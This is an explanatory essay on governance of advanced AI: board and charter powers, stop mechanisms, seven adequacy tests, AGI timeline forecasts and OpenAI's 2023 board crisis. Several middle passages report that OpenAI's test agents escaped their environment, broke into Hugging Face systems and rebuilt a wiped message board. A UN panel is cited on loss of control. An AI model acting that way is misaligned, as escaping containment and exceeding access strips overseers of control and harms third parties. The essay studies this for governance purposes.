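# Governance structures for advanced AI, and whether any is adequate whenever it arrives

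## What would make a governance structure for advanced AI adequate?

The governance of advanced AI covers the local and global rules and institutions that shape how people develop and use the most capable AI systems. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* adds that its purpose is to help the world choose what part these systems will play in its future. Much of the work concerns transformative AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that term for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) whose full deployment could profoundly change the economy, the labour market and national security.

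A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build advanced AI. These frontier developers train the most capable models. *California SB 53* (2025, AGORA's copy), the state's law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

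The main decisions to govern are whether to start a training run, whether to use the finished model inside the company, whether to release it, and whether to stop a run or a system already at work. Release gets most of the attention because outsiders can see it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal use as making a working system available only within the organisation that built it. Employees may use versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and may give these models permissions no customer gets, such as permission to launch new training runs. Internal use doesn't generate the user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from rivals that a release does, so regulators know only what the company chooses to tell them.

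This matters more as developers use their best models for AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes this practice as growing and subject to little outside oversight. A structure that governs only release may not take effect until such a model has already helped build its successor.

### Four layers of governance

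Power over these decisions sits in four layers: the company's charter and board, its contracts with outsiders, national law, and international agreement.

A corporation's board of directors hires and fires its executives. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the charter, the company's founding document, gives that power to someone else. This exception allows unusual arrangements. Directors owe the company and its stockholders loyalty and care, but the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that courts will not second-guess a decision that directors make carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly.

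A public benefit corporation, the form both OpenAI and Anthropic have taken, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This duty is weak because the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* lets directors satisfy it with any informed, disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve, and only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million, if that is less) may sue to enforce it.

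A voting share class is a group of shares with its own number of votes per share. Most public companies give every share one vote, but founders' shares sometimes carry 10 or even 50, according to *Supervoters and Stocks*, by the US brokerage regulator FINRA. If a company has 100 shares and its founders own 10 of them, with ten votes each, the founders outvote all the other owners by 100 votes to 90.

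A developer can sign a contract that promises an evaluator access to its models, or in principle one that gives an outsider the right to halt a release, without waiting for legislation. But a contract binds only those who sign it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a laboratory facing a halt that would set it back by years can withdraw, restructure, or move the work somewhere the contract does not apply. National law also binds developers that have not agreed to it, but only within the country's borders.

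Beyond a country's borders, governance depends on agreement between states. Such agreement is slow to reach, but it has worked even between enemies. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. International banking rules rely on a looser arrangement. The Basel Committee, which brings together authorities from 28 jurisdictions, writes common standards, and national supervisors oversee the banks.

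### Technical and institutional control

None of these layers is worth much if nobody can or will stop an AI system. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is whether people can monitor, constrain or stop the system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that they should. Institutional control depends on technical control, since a board cannot halt a system that evades every command to shut down. But technical control can exist without institutional control, so a working off switch may go unused.

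In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez gives the example of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and he died ten days later. A marked stop button was within reach and anyone was free to press it, but it was no rider's job to do so, and nobody did until a transit employee arrived.

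Perez then asks how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models from rival laboratories independently coded some 1,400 incidents from a public database. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he analysed, there was no stop. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element for deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores was mostly legal or institutional. Somebody could have intervened, but no one had clear authority to. For vehicles, robots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement), it was mostly the technical capacity. The 80% figure probably makes the record look worse than it is, because a database of harms will miss many systems that someone halted in time. The difference between these groups is more instructive, as it suggests that new legal powers alone would do little about the most autonomous systems.

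People can disagree about which kind of control failed even when the facts are fairly clear. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The United Nations announced the findings of its independent scientific panel in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel considers control lost once people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. It worried most that current training methods can give agents goals of their own. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that this treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery.

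They have a point, though the panel did name neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. That delay was an institutional failure, but technical control also failed. After OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

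### Seven tests

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) derived a list of aims for AI policy from the distinctive features of a world with superintelligent machines. The seven tests below draw on two later works. Rosenbacke and colleagues supply authority, information, independence, accountability and time, which they treat as a limit on the other four. Bostrom supplies durability, meaning that a structure must keep its integrity under great strain, and legitimacy, meaning that it must suit the relevant actors well enough that they adopt it and keep supporting it.

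| Test | A structure passes if | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop | a named person or body can halt a training run, a release or a running system, and not merely advise a halt. | Any worker on a Toyota line can pull a cord that stops the factory. |
| Information | whoever holds that authority sees the evidence that bears on the decision, including what the company would rather keep to itself. | A company that wants the public's money must first publish the risks in a prospectus. |
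| Independence | the people who check the company do not depend on it for their pay or their posts. | A football referee does not play for either side. |
| Accountability | identifiable people must explain what they decided, or failed to decide, and can face consequences for it. | An engineer signs the drawings for a bridge in her own name. |
| Speed | warning, challenge and decision all come while a stop can still change the outcome. | A stock exchange halts trading when prices fall to a level it fixed in advance. |
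| Durability | it still works when money, rivalry and politics push hardest against it. | A seat belt has to hold in a crash, not only on the drive to work. |
| Legitimacy | those who must adopt it, and those who must live with its decisions, have good reason to accept it. | Two neighbours in a boundary dispute agree on a surveyor before anyone measures. |

An adequate governance structure needs more than formal authority. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, yet it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want evidence that someone has used a stop mechanism or tested it under independent observation. Accountability has to cover both failing to stop a system and stopping it needlessly, since a needless stop can also do damage. Perez notes that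 pressing an escalator's stop button without good reason can injure the riders.

Some of the tests conflict. An overseer who is independent of a company still needs that company's staff to explain the evidence, and the people best able to interpret it have often worked for a laboratory or will later. Speed and legitimacy conflict more sharply. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models went from struggling to write one sensible line of code to writing most of the major AI companies' software. Few legislatures finish a major statute and its detailed rules in much less time than that. Bostrom expects that the faster events move, the more will depend on the judgment of whoever happens to hold the key posts. Those people will have no time to consult widely.

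Legitimacy is also the easiest test to weaken. Bostrom's requirement is mainly about adoption, since a structure will never exist unless companies, investors and governments find it acceptable. That is true, but a structure could satisfy every company and government with the power to block it and still give most of the people it affects no voice. The definition in the table therefore includes those who must live with the decisions.

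Rosenbacke and colleagues collect fifty older checks on power, from the Roman veto to the flight recorder, and find that theories of regulation, accountability and control share much the same conditions for an effective check. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove their own proposals would work. Societies built the older checks for slower technologies, mostly within one country, and for mistakes that people could mostly undo. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the remedy they propose. The conditions themselves are harder to dispute, because it is difficult to describe how a check on a powerful organisation could work if the check lacked authority, information or the time to use them.

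### Two meanings of "adequate"

A structure is adequate in the strict sense if it passes every test, and in the comparative sense if it is better than the available alternatives.

Bostrom judges adequacy by comparison with the alternatives. He says at the outset that no structure can achieve every goal and that the choice is between imperfect options. He proposes open global investment, in which companies with shareholders around the world develop AGI under government rules. He concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence under this arrangement, but asks, "compared to what?"

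The same arrangement can be adequate in one of the two senses and inadequate in the other. Suppose a company gives an outside evaluator a desk, full access and the right to publish, but no power to halt anything. This is inadequate in the strict sense because the evaluator lacks authority, but clearly adequate in the comparative sense if the only realistic alternative is no evaluator at all.

The strict reading puts a structure that fails one test in the same class as one that fails six, and anyone who holds out for a structure that passes every test leaves the present arrangements in place meanwhile. Under the comparative reading, a dangerous structure can count as adequate. The options Bostrom considers include a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project and international ones modelled on the physics laboratory CERN or the satellite consortium Intelsat. All of them are ways of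 building AGI, and the best of them may still not be good enough to justify going ahead. Deciding whether to go ahead at all requires the strict reading, so it is clearest to keep the word "adequate" for that.

How governance structures compare also depends on when transformative AI arrives. A treaty organisation that takes ten years to negotiate is a realistic option if it is twenty years away, but not if it is three. Bostrom therefore claims that his own model is better than the alternatives, especially if AGI comes soon.

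## Does it matter when transformative AI arrives?

If transformative AI is thirty years away, states have time to negotiate treaties, regulators can train staff, and researchers may learn to test these systems properly. If it is two years away, the world will have to manage with roughly the institutions it has now. It seems natural to conclude that governance could be adequate on a long timeline but not on a short one. A simple argument suggests that the date makes less difference than this:

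1. A structure is adequate only if it meets certain conditions, such as the seven tests.
2. No present structure meets them all.
3. The passage of time does not by itself supply the conditions that are missing.

So whether transformative AI arrives early or late, no governance structure will be adequate unless somebody has built a better one by then. An adequate structure may be possible, and people might build more in thirty years than in two, but waiting alone won't be enough.

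The first premise is partly a matter of definition, but it also assumes that some mistakes with transformative AI would be hard to undo. Societies have lived with patchy oversight of most technologies because they could correct their mistakes afterwards. If mistakes with transformative AI are just as easy to correct, a governance structure could fail a test or two and still work well enough.

The second premise covers every charter, contract and law now in force, so one counterexample would refute it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how even a promising arrangement can fall short. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used unusually deep access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had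 found most informative. METR's job was to assess the company, and it had no power to halt anything there.

The third premise is the most disputed, because more time would clearly help with some of the tests. Legitimacy requires consultation, which takes time, and information improves as researchers learn what to measure. But time alone won't make an evaluator independent if its income comes from the company it checks, or give anyone the power to halt a training run.

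Whether an overseer can act fast enough depends less on when AI becomes dangerous than on how fast it is improving around that time. An overseer that needs six months to reach a decision is too slow for a system that changes radically in one month, whether that happens in 2028 or in 2050. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's assessment persuaded him that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. It changed his view less on whether progress would then accelerate to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might still hold it back. AI could therefore arrive soon and then improve gradually, or arrive much later and improve suddenly.

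### How far forecasts differ

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey from April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert put it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster put it in 2047. After allowing for the 20%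 chance that it doesn't happen before 2100, the experts' medians imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

Single dates also don't show how unsure the panel is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty, across all the questions in the panel's earlier surveys.

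Recent experience suggests that these forecasters tend to underestimate the pace of AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel, but even he predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. The institute's survey shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its groups expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours. A model passed three hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

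But Todd scored forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and the use of AI at work over a short period, and nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050. A forecaster might have expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred and still be right that AI will take decades to outperform professionals in every office occupation. The most accurate forecasts were also those closest to everyday economic life. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

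The shortest timelines are often for a different milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This could exist years before the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, because it covers only one occupation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

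Serious estimates of when transformative AI will arrive therefore run from about a year from now to the second half of the century, with some chance that it never does. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has drawn up scenarios for AI up to 2030 that range from a plateau to faster progress. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, reports that the OECD considers the evidence too thin to rule any of them out. Designing a governance structure around one date would be reckless.

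### Collingridge's dilemma

Choosing when to act on a new technology was difficult long before AI. To prevent a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, a government could easily change the technology but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*).

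*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that knowledge of a technology's effects comes late because early technologies are still changing, and their effects appear only once people have built them into products and used them on a large scale. Control gets harder over time because competition, long lead times and scale make a mature technology inflexible, which Collingridge calls entrenchment. Frontier AI already shows some entrenchment. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, and each of their paying customers has some reason to object if a regulator switches a model off.

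*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that this choice is a true dilemma. One reason to agree is that knowledge and control both change by degrees, so there may be a middle period with enough of each. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the tension as typical of new technologies, which allows that institutions might overcome it. For example, a company that tests a model for dangerous abilities before release may learn of a harm before anyone suffers it.

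Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that people can later reverse or correct, instead of trying to predict a technology's effects. This advice suits some AI decisions better than others, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

The dilemma also looks different to a frontier developer, which can see its model's abilities months before the public does, while the model is still easy to change. Outsiders have neither this early knowledge nor this control. The hard problem in the early period may be that those who know enough to act have the most to lose by acting, more than that nobody knows enough. Passing the information test would weaken the dilemma considerably, and that depends more on outsiders' access than on when transformative AI arrives.

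Xavier takes up a related problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm, but acting early may entrench weak or badly aimed rules. Collingridge worried about technologies becoming too embedded to change, and the same can happen to the rules here.

### The speed of law and the speed of AI

*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma* (2018) links the dilemma to the common complaint that law changes more slowly than technology. The EU's AI Act gives a rough measure of the gap. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some parts already apply, but the first duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were postponed to December 2027, eighty months after the proposal.

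On the speed of AI progress, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured in *TasteVal* how efficiently models choose experiments in AI research. On each of eight tasks, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments on a single high-end chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. They also recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

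A model's "compute multiplier" is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the chip time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

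If something doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. With a doubling time of three months, six months contain two doublings, which makes 4-fold growth, and 24 months contain eight, which makes 256-fold growth. The result is extremely sensitive to the doubling time:

| Assumed doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months (fast end of the 95% confidence interval) | 12-fold | 18,000-fold |
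| 3 months (central estimate) | 4-fold | 256-fold |
| 5 months (slow end of the interval) | 2.3-fold | 28-fold |
| 14 months (the rate before December 2025) | 1.3-fold | 3.3-fold |

The figure of 256 illustrates how compounding works and is not a forecast. Taken literally, it would let a model match what the best expert achieved in 40 hours in about four minutes of chip time, but scoring a single attempt can take several minutes. The fast trend also rests on less than a year of data. When Jaffe and Sherburn measured the quality of a model's final result, regardless of computing time, they found no acceleration, with a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout.

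The tasks are easier than real research in some ways, because they have clear scores and quick feedback, and the model does not have to decide which problems are worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested roughly halved, although with so few tasks this could be chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the human experts' submissions did either. The results may also understate the models' abilities in other ways. For example, a run with Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as a run with a human expert, so a model with an equal budget might do better. Jaffe and Sherburn also fed their results into two existing models of AI progress, and call the output "naive extrapolations, not forecasts".

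The gap between law and technology is already visible in past data. The multiplier rose about 85-fold from GPT-4 in June 2023 to Opus 5.5 in 2026, while the EU was still preparing to apply its high-risk rules. A statute whose details depend on what models could do when legislators drafted it will be out of date at almost any of these rates.

### If it arrives soon

Companies and governments may not have clear evidence of the danger from transformative AI in time to settle their differences. This is the first difficulty with the hope, held by some people who expect transformative AI soon, that the danger will force them to do so. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

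*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in its work at Anthropic, estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A year's progress at the earlier pace would take a little over nine months at the low end and four months at the high end. A regulator might reasonably respond to these two situations in opposite ways. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave everyone else to decide on less evidence.

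Agreeing on a warning sign in advance does not remove the problem. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. This disagreement concerns a rule Anthropic wrote and events inside the company, and an international body would have less information to work with.

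The leading companies also gain from delay in governance. Each month that nobody can halt their work, they earn more revenue and use their best models to build better ones. A leader may welcome rules that hold its rivals back, but it has little reason to let anyone else veto its next training run. Companies further behind also have reason to resist such a veto, because a halt would keep them in second or third place.

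Governments can act quickly in an emergency, as they do in wars and banking crises. But they use the powers they already have and, as Bostrom expects, rely on the judgment of a few officials. An emergency order might stop a dangerous model, and so pass the tests of authority and speed, but still fail those of accountability and legitimacy.

### If it arrives late

If transformative AI is decades away, governments have more time to prepare but much less political incentive to act. A legislator who expects AGI in 2050 will probably have left office by then, while companies that oppose a new rule can lobby against it now. Warnings also become less persuasive when years pass without the predicted harm, even if forecasters had only assigned it a probability.

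Meanwhile, people gain a stake in the existing arrangements. Companies build their products on particular models, investors buy shares at prices that assume growth, and public agencies come to rely on systems they could not easily replace. Early governance arrangements are just as hard to undo. A company's charter, or a law that exempts a certain kind of model, benefits people who will then defend it, so a structure designed as a stopgap in 2026 may still be in place in 2045.

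This case against waiting is weaker than the one about short timelines, because a longer period would also bring benefits. Regulators would learn from more incidents, most of them presumably small, and researchers would have longer to work out how to tell whether a model is safe. This fits Collingridge's account, in which knowledge grows with time. But authority tends to weaken over the same years, so a structure may pass the information test only after it has lost the means to use the information.

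### AI as a "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a single arrival date for which institutions must be ready. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society and count as "normal" in their sense. They contrast this view with the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

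The argument depends on diffusion, the process by which people put an invention to use. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to retrain its staff, change its procedures and work out who is liable for errors. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of such human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in AI capabilities will. If so, institutions can adapt as they see the effects appear. Collingridge's dilemma also becomes milder, because there is a long period in which people know a good deal about the technology before it becomes hard to change.

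Several observations support this view besides the missing effect on GDP and jobs. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, argues that AI still has a negligible effect on everyday life, and that society resists change more than it did in earlier industrial upheavals. AI also seems to remain weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

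The answer depends largely on whether the danger comes before or after AI is widely used. Harms such as job losses or biased decisions arise through wide use, so slow adoption gives regulators time to respond. But a frontier developer that uses its own model for AI research faces fewer of the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere, and it doesn't need to wait for hospitals and schools. A model that escaped its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026, could also do damage before it had any customers.

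Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, considers the framework correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a cycle. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled in speed makes the possibility harder to dismiss, though it does not establish that such a cycle has begun.

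Kapoor and colleagues see existing institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform, so even on this view time alone is not enough. They can accept the third premise as it stands. They disagree with more worried writers about how much reform is necessary and how long there is to do it.

Others hold that time helps if people use it, and the record since 2021 supports this view. When the EU proposed its AI Act that year, California had no law on frontier AI, and no outside evaluator had published a study like METR's from inside Anthropic. Both exist now because legislators, researchers and some of the companies worked to produce them. With ten more years, they could presumably do much more. Anyone who wants developers to slow down, as Amodei does, therefore also needs a plan for how to use the extra months.

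### Measures that make sense on any timeline

Because the forecasts are this far apart, the best measures to start with are those that would be useful if transformative AI came in 2028 and would have few downsides if it came in 2050. Xavier proposes a framework for public institutions that should work whether progress slows, continues or accelerates. It draws together official reports and research on digital government. Nobody has tested it, but several of its parts also apply to frontier developers.

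One option is to use triggers that depend on events instead of dates. If a model shows a certain ability, or a certain kind of incident occurs, stricter controls or an independent review follow automatically. On a slow timeline, the trigger goes unused. It must be worded carefully, though. Xavier notes that much recent progress has come from methods applied after a model's main training and from giving models more computing power when they answer. A law that defines frontier models only by the size of the training run, as California's does, may therefore miss some of the systems that matter.

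Anthropic's disputed threshold suggests that someone outside the company should also be able to see the evidence on which the trigger depends, and that the rule should state in advance what happens while people disagree about it. The company gains by prolonging the argument if work continues during a dispute, but has a reason to produce its evidence quickly if work pauses.

Rules also need a fixed date for revision, so that a poor early choice does not become permanent. Xavier suggests reviews every three or six months. That would be very frequent for a legislature, but ordinary enough for a regulator that can amend its own technical standards. Even so, if the recent trend in Jaffe and Sherburn's measure continues, models would become four times as efficient in the six months between half-yearly reviews.

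Naming a person who can stop an AI system, and practising how to stop it, is also worthwhile whenever transformative AI arrives, because today's AI agents already cause incidents. So is building what Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they consider the most neglected defence. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is better protected against both an AI-assisted attack next year and an ordinary power cut in 2050.

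Governments can begin talks on a treaty organisation now, even if it is years away and there is no settled forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. They can agree on smaller things first, such as how to report incidents to one another, so that the effort is not wasted if transformative AI arrives before the treaty.

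## What happened when a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI?

From 2015 until October 2025, the board of a charity had final authority over everything OpenAI did. This is the fullest trial so far of a charter meant to put the public ahead of investors at a frontier developer. In November 2023 the board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days.

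### From charity to capped profit

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit. Its legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. *Not For Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, says the founders feared that Google, which owned DeepMind, would otherwise build AGI for its shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity.

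OpenAI also published a statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter, which, despite its name, is not the company's legal founding document. In it, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

Donors gave OpenAI $130.5 million, which turned out to be far too little, so in 2019 the board created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, illustrates the costs with GPT-3, which was released in 2020 and took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

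OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. Later investors negotiated their own caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post, reports that Altman said the multiple was in single digits by 2021. The caps still let investors earn a lot from ordinary commercial success, but if AGI produced wealth on a scale no company had ever seen, most of it would go to the nonprofit.

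The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and was not obliged to make a profit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even at the expense of their stakes. Microsoft invested billions and supplied the supercomputers, but its licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. In May 2023 Altman testified to Congress that "the Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

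### Five days in November 2023

The board then had six members, including Altman and Brockman, the company's president. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On Friday, November 17, these four removed Altman as chief executive and removed both him and Brockman from the board.

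In a statement quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, the board accused Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and so hindering its work. It gave the public no example. The directors believed that they could not oversee the company because Altman was not telling them enough. Part-time directors have difficulty proving this, since much of what they know about a company comes from its chief executive.

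Brockman resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed news of three more departures, including the director of research. Microsoft responded mildly at first. O'Brien (2023), of the Associated Press, quoted the company's statement that it remained committed to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board had made interim chief executive. But Murati worked to bring Altman back, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account published by DeepLearning.AI. On November 19 the board replaced her with its second chief executive in three days, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

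Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Reuters reported that investors were considering a lawsuit against the board. Late on November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

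The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for OpenAI and concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety had not prompted the decision.

The directors lacked the practical power to make the dismissal last. OpenAI depended on a few hundred people who were free to leave and on computers that Microsoft supplied. If the four directors had refused to reverse it, they would have kept control of a company with hardly any staff, while much the same team continued its work at Microsoft with no duty to humanity. Just as a laboratory can move its work beyond the reach of a contract, OpenAI's employees could move theirs beyond the reach of the board, without the company's consent.

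OpenAI's critics have said that its employees revolted because of the money they stood to make from the company's growth. OpenAI's lawyers reply that there is "zero support" for this and that the staff were loyal to Altman and to the mission. The employees' motives matter for judging their conduct, but the board would have been powerless either way.

Some of the board's weakness was avoidable. The directors had not lined up a successor who agreed with them, and they gave employees little to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. A board might also be able to block a single dangerous model if it published its evidence, because employees who would not accept the unexplained firing of a popular leader might still accept a well-justified delay. A board's power to halt a model remains largely untested, since the dispute in November 2023 was over Altman's dismissal.

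### The restructuring of October 2025

In the following months OpenAI added five independent directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and opened a whistleblower hotline. OpenAI's lawyers say that many investors declined to take part in recent funding rounds because the capped stakes were unfamiliar, and that those who did invest made their money conditional on a change of structure. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation should run the whole business. The nonprofit would own shares in it and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science.

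OpenAI could not easily end the nonprofit's control without the agreement of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, who both had powers to protect charitable assets. Jennings had opened a review in October 2024. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. That October both attorneys general agreed, on conditions, not to object to OpenAI's restructuring.

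The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. When the deal closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The caps disappeared, so all of them now own ordinary shares with no limit on how much they can rise in value. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

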